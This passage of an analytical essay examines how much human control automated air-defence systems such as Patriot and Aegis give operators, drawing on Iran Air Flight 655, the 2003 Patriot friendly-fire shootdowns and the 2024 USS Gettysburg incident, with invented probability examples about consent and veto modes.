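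Navies also restrict command by veto mostly to defence and routine procedures, where delay is dangerous or the stakes are low. For instance, when a foreign warship challenges the ship, an officer may give an authorised reply and tell the captain immediately afterwards. Captains never delegate the launch of strike weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. A headquarters ashore plans and approves that mission, and there is usually time to ask. For ballistic missile defence, the headquarters can tell a ship where to look, but its communications are too slow to control the engagement, so the commander at sea keeps the veto.

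### When the worst-case default stays on

The usual argument for veto mode is based on a heavy attack, and the objection is that crews then leave the mode on when there is no such attack. Patriot is the best-documented case. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, few people would have worried about hitting a stray aircraft. Patriot had to work lower down, among ordinary air traffic, and when it entered service the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away confident in the mode and continued to rely on it.

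In 2003, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation, which heavy missile attacks would require, was a poor match for these conditions. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Whether $p$ exceeds the break-even point of 0.79 depends heavily on the traffic. Suppose the system proposes to engage every real missile. In an attack by 100 missiles among 100 friendly aircraft, $p$ would stay above 0.79 even if the system also proposed to shoot at 26 of the friendly aircraft. With nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, $p$ would stay above 0.79 only if the system made no more than two such mistakes.

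Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, so nine of its 11 engagements, or 82 per cent, were against real missiles. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, that share would narrowly favour veto mode in the invented case. But 11 engagements are far too few to settle the matter, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 48 to 98 per cent. The count also omits any proposed engagements that crews stopped.

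Switching to consent mode when things are quiet, the obvious remedy, causes errors of its own. After Patriot shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley writes that radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

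The Air Force then went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how many would have got through under the rule.

These episodes don't show that a fixed default is safer. Suppose the system in the invented case proposes equal numbers of targets in quiet periods and in attacks, and that half the targets are hostile in quiet periods and 95 per cent are in attacks. Always using consent mode then produces an average of 12.75 errors per 100 proposals, always using veto mode produces 15.2, and switching perfectly between them produces 9.7. If the crew is sometimes in the wrong mode but knows which mode it is in, switching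 still produces fewer errors than always using consent mode, unless the mode is wrong more than a third of the time.

A crew that is mistaken about the mode is in much more trouble. It may withhold approval to fire on a friendly aircraft, believing this will protect the aircraft, when the system will fire unless the crew vetoes it. Or it may wait for the system to shoot at a missile when the system needs consent to fire. If the crew stays silent in all such cases, the system hits every friend in quiet periods and fires on no hostiles in attacks. Switching modes loses its advantage once the crew is mistaken about the mode roughly one time in twenty.

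In the F-18 accident, one order both readied the launchers and released the shot. Separate controls would have let the director prepare without firing. Everyone who can give or carry out such an order, at headquarters as well as at the battery, also needs to see whether silence currently means fire or hold fire. To stop a wartime setting from lasting for years, designers could make veto mode expire unless a commander renews it. The system would have to warn the crew well before the change, because a crew that missed it during an attack would still expect the system to fire without an order.

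## Setting firing rules in advance: Aegis warships

Before meeting a target, crews on Aegis warships decide much of what the ship's combat system will do if they don't intervene. Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, and several allied navies also use it. When it tracks an object, it may show a recommendation on a screen or launch a missile, depending on the rules the crew has entered. Much of the human judgement behind a shot can therefore come hours or months earlier.

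### Writing the rules

Aegis crews call their firing rules doctrine statements. The best public description is in *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Each statement has an "if" part, which describes a kind of track by features such as speed, height, direction and IFF reply, and a "then" part, which sets how far the software may go towards firing.

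A hypothetical statement might read, "If a track is heading for the ship, is low and fast, and has no friendly identification, engage it." Here is how it would apply to four tracks.

| Track | Heading for the ship | Low and fast | No friendly identification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engage |
| Airliner climbing after take-off | Yes | No | Yes | Leave alone |
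| Friendly jet returning to its carrier | Yes | Yes | No | Leave alone |
| The same jet with a failed IFF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engage |

The statement gets the first three right. It can't distinguish the last one from the missile, because only the IFF reply set them apart. The crew could add a condition, such as requiring the track to be outside the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return. That would protect the jet, but a missile flying down the corridor would no longer match, and somebody would have to notice it and engage it by hand.

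Statements can also overlap, so that one covers a track the crew meant another to exclude. A crew that can switch 20 statements on and off separately has more than a million possible combinations, far too many to test. Galluch grouped the statements so that, in a major attack, one button would activate a set whose overlaps the crew had already tested. Scharre calls this saturation doctrine, for when operators face too many threats to judge one by one, and contrasts it with the statements a crew uses when it has time to examine each track.

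Testing a few packages is feasible, but whoever presses the button adopts every judgement in the package at once, including any that suited a different stretch of sea. Nobody will have time to reread them.

### From manual to Auto-Special

Scharre describes four levels of automation:

| Mode | What the software does | What a human must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Direct the engagement | Holds fire |
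| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit a matching track | Decide to fire | Holds fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the preparation | Take a positive action before launch | Holds fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires on a matching track | Nothing, except to stop it | Fires |

Only Auto-Special is veto mode. "Auto SM" sounds like veto mode but is consent mode, which makes it an unfortunate choice of name. (SM is the Navy's abbreviation for its Standard Missile.)

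A crew can set one statement to Auto-Special and leave the rest at lower levels, so the ship may not be in a single mode. It is more useful to ask which statements are at Auto-Special and which tracks now on the screen would match them. The crew could then see, for example, that the system would fire by itself only on low, fast tracks from the east.

Somebody still has to switch Auto-Special on, and in a sense that person consents to every shot that follows, but only by approving the statement's description of a target. If a friendly aircraft later fits that description, the person will never have considered that aircraft, and the only judgement about it will be the one an operator can make during the veto window.

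### Ways to stop

The crew has several means of stopping fire, and they do different things.

| Order or control | What it stops | What happens to a missile already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a doctrine statement | Later engagements under that statement | It continues |
| "Break engage" | The engagement of one track | Depends on the missile and how far the engagement has gone |
| "Cease fire" | Further shots | It continues |
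| "Hold fire" | All firing, as an emergency | The crew must prevent the interception if it can |
| Fire-inhibit switch | Every launch from the ship | It continues |

Confusing "cease fire" with "hold fire" could kill a friendly pilot. The Pentagon's *Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* has long defined "cease fire", in air defence, as an order to stop launching missiles but let those already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight, if technically possible. An officer who sees a missile heading for a friendly jet and orders "cease fire" has therefore not ordered the crew to stop that missile.

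The fire-inhibit switch is the least selective of these controls and probably the most dependable. According to Scharre, it has a key, and none of the ship's weapons can launch while the switch is red, whatever mode the software is in. A crew that doubts its software can still rely on the switch, but stopping all firing leaves the ship undefended.

### A good rule with bad equipment

The crew writes a doctrine statement on the assumption that its equipment will work. Friendly aircraft identify themselves through IFF and report their positions over Link 16, a radio network on which American and allied units share tracks. As an invented example, suppose that over some period IFF fails to mark 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, Link 16 independently fails to mark 5 per cent, and 20 missiles arrive. Both systems then fail to mark one friendly aircraft in 1,000.

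| Equipment | Friendly aircraft without a friendly label, per 1,000 flights | Missiles for each unlabelled friend |
|---|---|---|
| Both working | 1 | 20 |
| IFF down | 50 | 0.4 |
| Both down | 1,000 | 0.02 |

In the earlier invented comparison of defaults, veto mode was better only when hostiles outnumbered friends by more than 3.75 to 1 among the proposed targets. If the unlabelled friends meet the statement's other conditions, Auto-Special is right by a wide margin in the top row and badly wrong in the middle row, even though the statement is the same in both.

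Permission to fire should therefore depend on whether the equipment it relies on is working. When IFF fails, the software could switch the affected statements from Auto-Special to a consent mode and alert the crew. This would work if the failure is detected, but not if faulty equipment still appears to work. It also would not help if the person giving consent believed the same wrong label.

### Iran Air Flight 655

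On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The main record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, attached their own reviews.

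The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft shared that airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's historical command, says the cruiser had crossed into Iranian waters in pursuit of the boats. When its forward gun jammed, Captain William Rogers turned the ship so hard to bring the other gun into position that loose objects flew across the room where the crew was tracking the aircraft.

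Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from the first detection of the airliner to the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision but, by Crist's account, had less than a minute to decide.

The misidentification began with IFF. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, while airliners use Mode III. An operator aimed the ship's IFF equipment at the area around the airport, received a Mode II reply and announced an F-14. But the equipment did not automatically follow the moving aircraft, and the reply probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground. The crew never received it again. An officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight. As Cox recounts, a sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight because the room was dark, Dubai and Bandar Abbas were in different time zones, and the airliner had left 27 minutes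 late.

By the time Rogers had to choose, what he was hearing differed from what his ship's equipment had recorded:

| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the missiles left | Descending towards the ship |
| IFF | A steady civilian reply, and one early military reply | The reply of an Iranian F-14 |
| Route | A few miles off the centre line of a 20-mile-wide air corridor | Had left the route for an attack position |

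The reports of a descent came mainly from a petty officer responsible for updating the air picture. According to Crist, he broke in on the command circuit whenever he could, because he feared that the officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own console showed the aircraft climbing. The officer beside Rogers who advised him on air defence had the same information on his console, but passed the reports on without checking it.

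Crist's explanation was that stress and fatigue had led the petty officer to see what he expected. Cox offers a more mechanical explanation, that the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a distant US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got accurately described the jet rather than the airliner. The two explanations are compatible, since the wrong number could have started the belief in a descent and expectation could have kept it going while the console showed a climb.

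Rogers gave the order to fire with the aircraft about ten miles away. Two missiles hit it.

### What consent failed to prevent

Rogers, the captain, had the power to refuse and chose to shoot. Aegis did not fire on its own, so this was not a failed veto. For a while, requiring his consent worked as its advocates would hope. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored his warnings, and his air-defence adviser asked him to do so, but he waited because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might give off. The need for his consent protected the passengers while he had doubts, but the aircraft came closer, the reports grew more alarming and he stopped waiting.

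Rogers had weaker safeguards than usual that morning. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat next to his own, which left a less experienced officer supervising the operators. Crist concluded that this removed a check on what the operators reported. Rogers also exercised "command by negation", leaving the air picture to the trusted officer beside him while he kept his own display on the boats.

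Crist thought the last false report that the airliner was descending may have been pivotal in the decision to fire. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that range could have attacked even while climbing. If Crowe was right, a better display of altitude might not have saved the airliner.

Crowe wrote that even without the mistaken F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A standing order of the regional command, made long before, required ships to label every track that originated in Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist had that guidance corrected afterwards. The order was a kind of firing rule, though no computer carried it out. Under it, every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was assumed hostile until shown otherwise, and Flight 655 had to answer a warship's radio calls to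 clear itself. Cox counts ten warnings, all on distress frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies that the flight's busy pilots were using.

Whether a doctrine statement would have done better than the crew depends on its conditions. One that required a descending track would not have matched, because the computer had the correct height all along, but one that relied on the identity label would have matched, because the crew had entered the aircraft as an F-14. Automation can remove mistakes people make when they read data aloud, but it still acts on mistakes they type in. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, so people still had to make that judgement during the fight.

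Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. According to Cox, he pointed his ship's missile radar at it and saw no reaction, whereas a fighter would probably have reacted. His radar also showed a steady climb and no signals typical of an F-14. Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, with their much better radar, had better information than he did.

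Carlson's reasoning made sense for the radars but not for the people using them. A second ship is a useful check only if its crew reports disagreement even when they think they are probably wrong. It would have taken about three seconds to say "We hold this as an airliner, climbing." That might not have changed Rogers's mind, but it would have given him a reason to ask for the altitude again.

Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that officers wouldn't have to shift their attention between displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire. That confirmation would probably add little delay, since checking a number on the console in front of you takes two or three seconds, and 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision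 to fire.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile missed the other jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy released its investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025.

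The cruiser had been defending the carrier's group against drones and cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and planners had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because no tanker ship was available to refuel the fleet. Its officers took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and many of its watch team did not know when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

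The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists intermittent IFF faults, including out-of-date replies on the screen and replies that the system failed to match with its tracks. Link 16 kept dropping out, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. Shortly before the shots, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. An early-warning aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it was also having radar trouble.

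Then the watch changed, and the sailors who took over did not know that IFF was faulty. People on the ship also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Two tracks marked "unknown" were heading towards the carrier. The team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to engage.

That belief was reasonable only if IFF and Link 16 were working, because a missing friendly reply means nothing when the receiver is broken. The watch team treated the missing replies as informative because nobody had told them otherwise. Investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025).

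A human also consented to the shots on the Gettysburg, so the incident is little evidence of how well crews supervise Auto-Special. On the Vincennes, the equipment had the correct height but the crew misreported it. On the Gettysburg, the screen was misleading, and investigators criticised the crew for relying on it too much, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Telling operators to trust their displays more would have helped in 1988 but made things worse in 2024. Operators need to know which of the sources behind a label is working at that moment.

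A crew can easily check whether IFF is working by counting missing replies from friendly aircraft. Suppose ten are flying in known positions and working equipment has a 2 per cent chance of missing each reply. Two or more replies would then be missing by chance in fewer than one check in 60, and four or more in about three checks in 100,000. Regular counts would expose an intermittent fault that the equipment's self-test does not detect. The next watch would also need to know about the fault, so the screen should always show the state of IFF, and crews should not rely only on a handover conversation.

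### The finding about the captain

Press accounts of the central finding differ by one word. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes investigators as calling the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", as do The Aviationist, Breaking Defense and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy's announcement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), contains neither phrase. "Reasonable" is better supported because four outlets give it, but the criticism is much the same either way.

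The announcement puts less weight on the captain. It cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. In their fuller judgement, as quoted by TWZ, the investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team around him could not help him regain it. They also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shots.

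Crowe had written in 1988 that Rogers had no other prudent or responsible course. The Gettysburg investigators reached nearly the opposite verdict, although both captains fired on friendly or civilian aircraft that their crews had misidentified. Crowe judged Rogers by what was in his mind at the time, while the Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against the "totality of information" available. The later standard is more useful to a designer, because applying it means finding out why information that was on the ship, or one radio call away, never reached the person who had to consent.

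### Five minutes without a stop order

The cruiser fired between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Universal Time on 21 December, which was 22 December in the Red Sea. Air Force Times reports that at 11:25 the legal adviser on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the cruiser had taken for a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes".

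That officer was almost certainly on the carrier group's staff, not on the cruiser. A battle watch captain normally runs the watch for an admiral, while a cruiser's own captain and tactical action officer control its weapons. The newspaper also reports the finding in its account of what the group's staff saw and did. This matters for the design of the veto because, if so, the officer's silence was a failure to overrule another ship, and a stop order would have had to reach the cruiser from another unit to have any effect.

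A prompt order from the staff would probably have come too late to prevent the first shot. The five minutes began with the first report of an engagement, when the cruiser had already fired or was about to. Once the missile was launched, saving that jet would have required a "hold fire" order and a way for the cruiser to stop the missile in the few seconds left. There was a better chance earlier, when anyone who knew where the returning aircraft were could have corrected the two "unknown" labels. Investigators concluded that people across the group had the information and time to do so.

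A stop order could have prevented the second launch. By TWZ's account, the crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode and only then saw another one launch, which left an interval, perhaps of less than a minute, for the order. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the admiral in command of the group should have stopped the launch. Most of the five minutes passed after the second launch, when an order could no longer have saved either jet. But the cruiser had also targeted a third jet, and until somebody gave the order, that jet was protected only by the restraint of the cruiser's crew.

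### Getting a stop from one ship to another

A stop order given on another ship has to pass through more people than one given at the firing console. Suppose a staff officer takes 15 seconds to notice the problem, 10 to decide and 5 to speak. The cruiser's watch then takes 10 seconds to hear the order and pass it on, and an operator takes 5 to carry it out. If the cruiser is a minute away from its next shot, these 45 seconds leave 15 to spare. If the staff officer first spends 20 seconds asking the admiral's permission, the order takes effect too late.

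Each step can also fail outright. If each of the five works nine times in ten, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time, however fast it is. Removing two steps raises that to 73 per cent. The obvious two to remove are the permission and relay steps. Anyone who sees a friendly aircraft under fire could have standing authority to order a stop, on a circuit that the firing operator hears directly.

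TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A sender can't tell which happened, so a stop order needs an immediate acknowledgement. A sender who doesn't get one should repeat the order on another circuit without waiting to find out why. The order should also not depend on the network that produced the mistaken picture. If someone had sent a stop order only over Link 16 that night, the fault that hid the jets could also have blocked the order.

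A "break engage" order for a single track disrupts the ship's defense least, but the caller has to name the track. A pilot who says "stop shooting at us" doesn't know the track number the cruiser has given the aircraft, and even a captain can use the wrong number, as happened on the Vincennes. In those circumstances, only an order to stop all firing is quick enough.

A general stop is dangerous if real missiles are arriving. In the earlier example of a five-missile raid, losing one of three attempts cut the chance of stopping them all from 87 to 62 per cent. If nothing hostile is in the air, a 15-second pause does no harm. A sensible arrangement might be to halt new launches briefly on any friendly-fire call, keep the launchers ready, and let the captain resume fire against individual tracks that the team has rechecked. Crews would have to practise this, because the captain must resume fire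 quickly when some of the tracks are real missiles. They would also have to agree which words apply to missiles the ship has already launched.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post written before the Navy released its findings, argues for a technical remedy. It claims that the shootdown could not have happened if the ship's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft, had been working. That claim is too strong. Shared radar data would have made the mistake less likely, but the network can also send a wrong label to every ship at once. Someone would still need to speak first, and several people in the carrier's group already had enough information to object.

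### What the Navy changed

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. According to TWZ, the IFF problem affected other ships besides the Gettysburg, so any of them might have shown a friendly aircraft to its crew as unknown. The Navy has also begun 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships.

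Repairing IFF across the fleet should reduce the number of friendly aircraft without a label. In the invented example, it fell from 50 in 1,000 flights to one. This gain is more certain than the gain from training, because the number of training initiatives measures effort, not how often a watch team would now question an "unknown" label or stop a second shot.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, took some of the blame for a problem that neither remedy quite covers. When he signed off the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group from the state of its equipment and its proficiency. A radio network that dropped out, an IFF set that sometimes showed old replies and an exercise cut short had each looked tolerable alone. A commander who writes firing rules in advance could also set a limit on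 such combinations. If IFF is unreliable and the ship has barely trained with the aircraft around it, the rule might require a second unit to confirm any unknown track near the carrier before the cruiser fires, unless an impact is seconds away.

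## Showing operators what the system will do next: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An Aegis crew can choose which of its doctrine statements may fire a missile. In 2003, Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, let its crews choose only between a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. That spring it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In each case the soldiers lacked information that a display could have shown them. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw a label but not how little evidence supported it. In the F/A-18's case, by one account, an officer did not realise that an order to prepare the launchers would also fire one.

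### Two modes and few places to intervene

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers run engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out the threats but fires only if an operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement.

The computer can also identify tracks by itself, using their location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). An operator in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving a shot at something that only the computer has identified.

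Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was nearly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence how the computer reached its decisions during an engagement. Such a control might require the operator's consent for shots along one approach route, or require data from a second sensor before the system classifies a track as a missile. Without such controls, an operator who distrusts one kind of classification must veto the resulting shots one at a time or give up the automatic mode.

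This was partly because Patriot had inherited its logic from Safeguard, a nuclear missile defence system. Safeguard's crew gave approval to engage, and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle the ambiguous tracks that are common in crowded airspace. Operators had to resolve those tracks, and they did not always have the time or expertise.

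There were warnings before the 2003 shootdowns. Crews had reported close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, though Hawley treats these reports as anecdotal. In 1992 he drafted a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and he argued unsuccessfully for caution in using the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

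### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol that meant an anti-radiation missile was heading straight for them. Patriot had no general air defence role in the war, but its crews could fire at such missiles in self-defence. The crew's IFF equipment interrogated the track and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

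Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the aircraft happened to fit them as it descended to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Coalition aircraft could answer two IFF signals, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. Those codes might not have saved the aircraft, since a power failure could have disabled both modes, but the inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

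Investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the mission, so the fault may have gone unnoticed since take-off. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a controller after taking off.

The crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was one of a pair and the other aircraft's IFF worked. With a full air picture, the crew might have seen an unidentified track alongside an identified Tornado, a strong hint that the second aircraft was friendly too.

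The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A plain symbol looks the same whether a track meets the criteria by a wide margin or is about to stop meeting them.

Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, of course. Let $p$ again be the chance that the track is hostile, with $C_F$ the harm from hitting a friend and $C_H$ the harm from letting a hostile through. Suppose that a short wait would reveal a friend with probability $r$ and would lower the chance of stopping a real missile by $d$. Waiting then has the lower expected loss when

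$$(1-p)\,r\,C_F > p\,d\,C_H.$$

If $r$ is 0.7, $d$ is 0.05 and the two harms are equal (all invented figures), the crew should wait unless more than 93 per cent of such tracks are real missiles. If waiting halved the chance of an interception, the threshold would fall to 58 per cent. A crew can't do this calculation in a minute, but whoever writes the firing rules can do it beforehand, and the system can then display how long it is safe to wait.

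Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The inquiry gives them about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction. These accounts may measure different intervals, but the difference matters for design. The invented operator used earlier, with a median response of 12 seconds, would respond within 10 seconds only 36 per cent of the time, but almost always within a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had time to check again but little further information to check.

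The two governments also explained the accident differently. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how Patriot classified tracks or how its crews worked. The British list is more useful to a designer because some transponders will always fail.

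Even rare failures add up in a war of that size. Given 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, the Defense Science Board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a mistaken shootdown, two million observations would produce two.

### The F/A-18

By Hawley's account, the batteries in the second shootdown had their launchers on standby, as a makeshift second look, but were still in automatic mode. The possible combinations show why that was dangerous:

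| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Waits for approval, then fires |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless somebody stops it |

An order to bring the launchers to ready moves a battery from the middle column to the right-hand one. In semi-automatic mode the order only prepares the battery to fire, but in automatic mode it starts a launch if the system is already tracking something it has classified as a missile. Hawley thinks the tactical director who gave the order on 2 April either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

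Putting the launchers on standby had turned a veto mode into a crude consent mode, but the control that gave consent appeared only to ready the launchers. It also applied to the launchers rather than to a particular track, so an operator who readied them to meet one threat would have released a shot at any other track the system had decided to engage.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains how radar interference could have produced the false missile track. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that resembled a ballistic missile's path. As the interceptor neared the predicted meeting point, it switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found the F/A-18, which happened to be there. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had shot at.

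The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also identified it as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

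These accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. They might be compatible, since Hawley says the order to ready the launchers amounted to an order to engage, and a short official summary could have recorded it as one. Hawley studied the incident closely and, unlike the summary, explains how the launch happened. But he was writing 14 years later, and the case supports an argument he had been making since 1992. If Central Command's version is right, a clearer display of the mode would not have saved the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, because the people in charge believed they were shooting at a missile.

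The second battery's report was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a radar reports a missile 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 1 per cent of the time when there isn't. One report then multiplies the odds of a real missile by 95, and two independent reports multiply them by about 9,000. If the same interference can cause false reports on both radars, the second report adds almost nothing. The earlier suggestion to let Patriot fire by default only when a second radar confirms a missile therefore works only if the radars can't cause false reports on each other. The system would need to check how close together they are or use a different kind of sensor.

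### Consent, veto or the wrong idea of the mode

The shootdowns involved different mistakes, which need different remedies:

| Decision | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, before launch | The crew chose to fire on a mislabelled aircraft | Consent |
| F/A-18, before launch, according to Hawley | An order meant as preparation set off automatic fire | Knowledge of the mode |
| F/A-18, before launch, according to Central Command | The command centre ordered two missiles fired at a mislabelled aircraft | Consent |
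| F/A-18, after launch | Nobody aborted the engagement | Veto, if there was enough evidence to justify a stop |

Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. That fits the British account of the Tornado. Switching every battery to consent mode would therefore not have been enough, because a crew that has learned to trust the label will approve shots based on it.

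In a third friendly-fire incident that spring, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, causing no casualties. Patriots probably did not shoot down the three American F-15Es lost to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026. Press reports described in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter, though Janes calls the claim uncorroborated.

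### Whether to reprimand the tactical director

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to stop the engagement after launch, when the board believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do.

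The board had a point, because Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and that power is of little use if the person holding it has no duty to use it. But the director, unlike the board, did not know that there was no ballistic missile. The system may have held evidence that one person could not see or understand in the seconds available.

A fair way to settle such a dispute would be to replay the recorded displays and radio calls, at their original speed, to other qualified directors who don't know how the incident ended. If most stopped the engagement, the reprimand would look reasonable. If hardly any did, the Army should change the display or the training, because replacing the director would probably lead to the same result.

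Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. The two positions are compatible if commanders declined to follow the board's recommendation.

### What the Army changed

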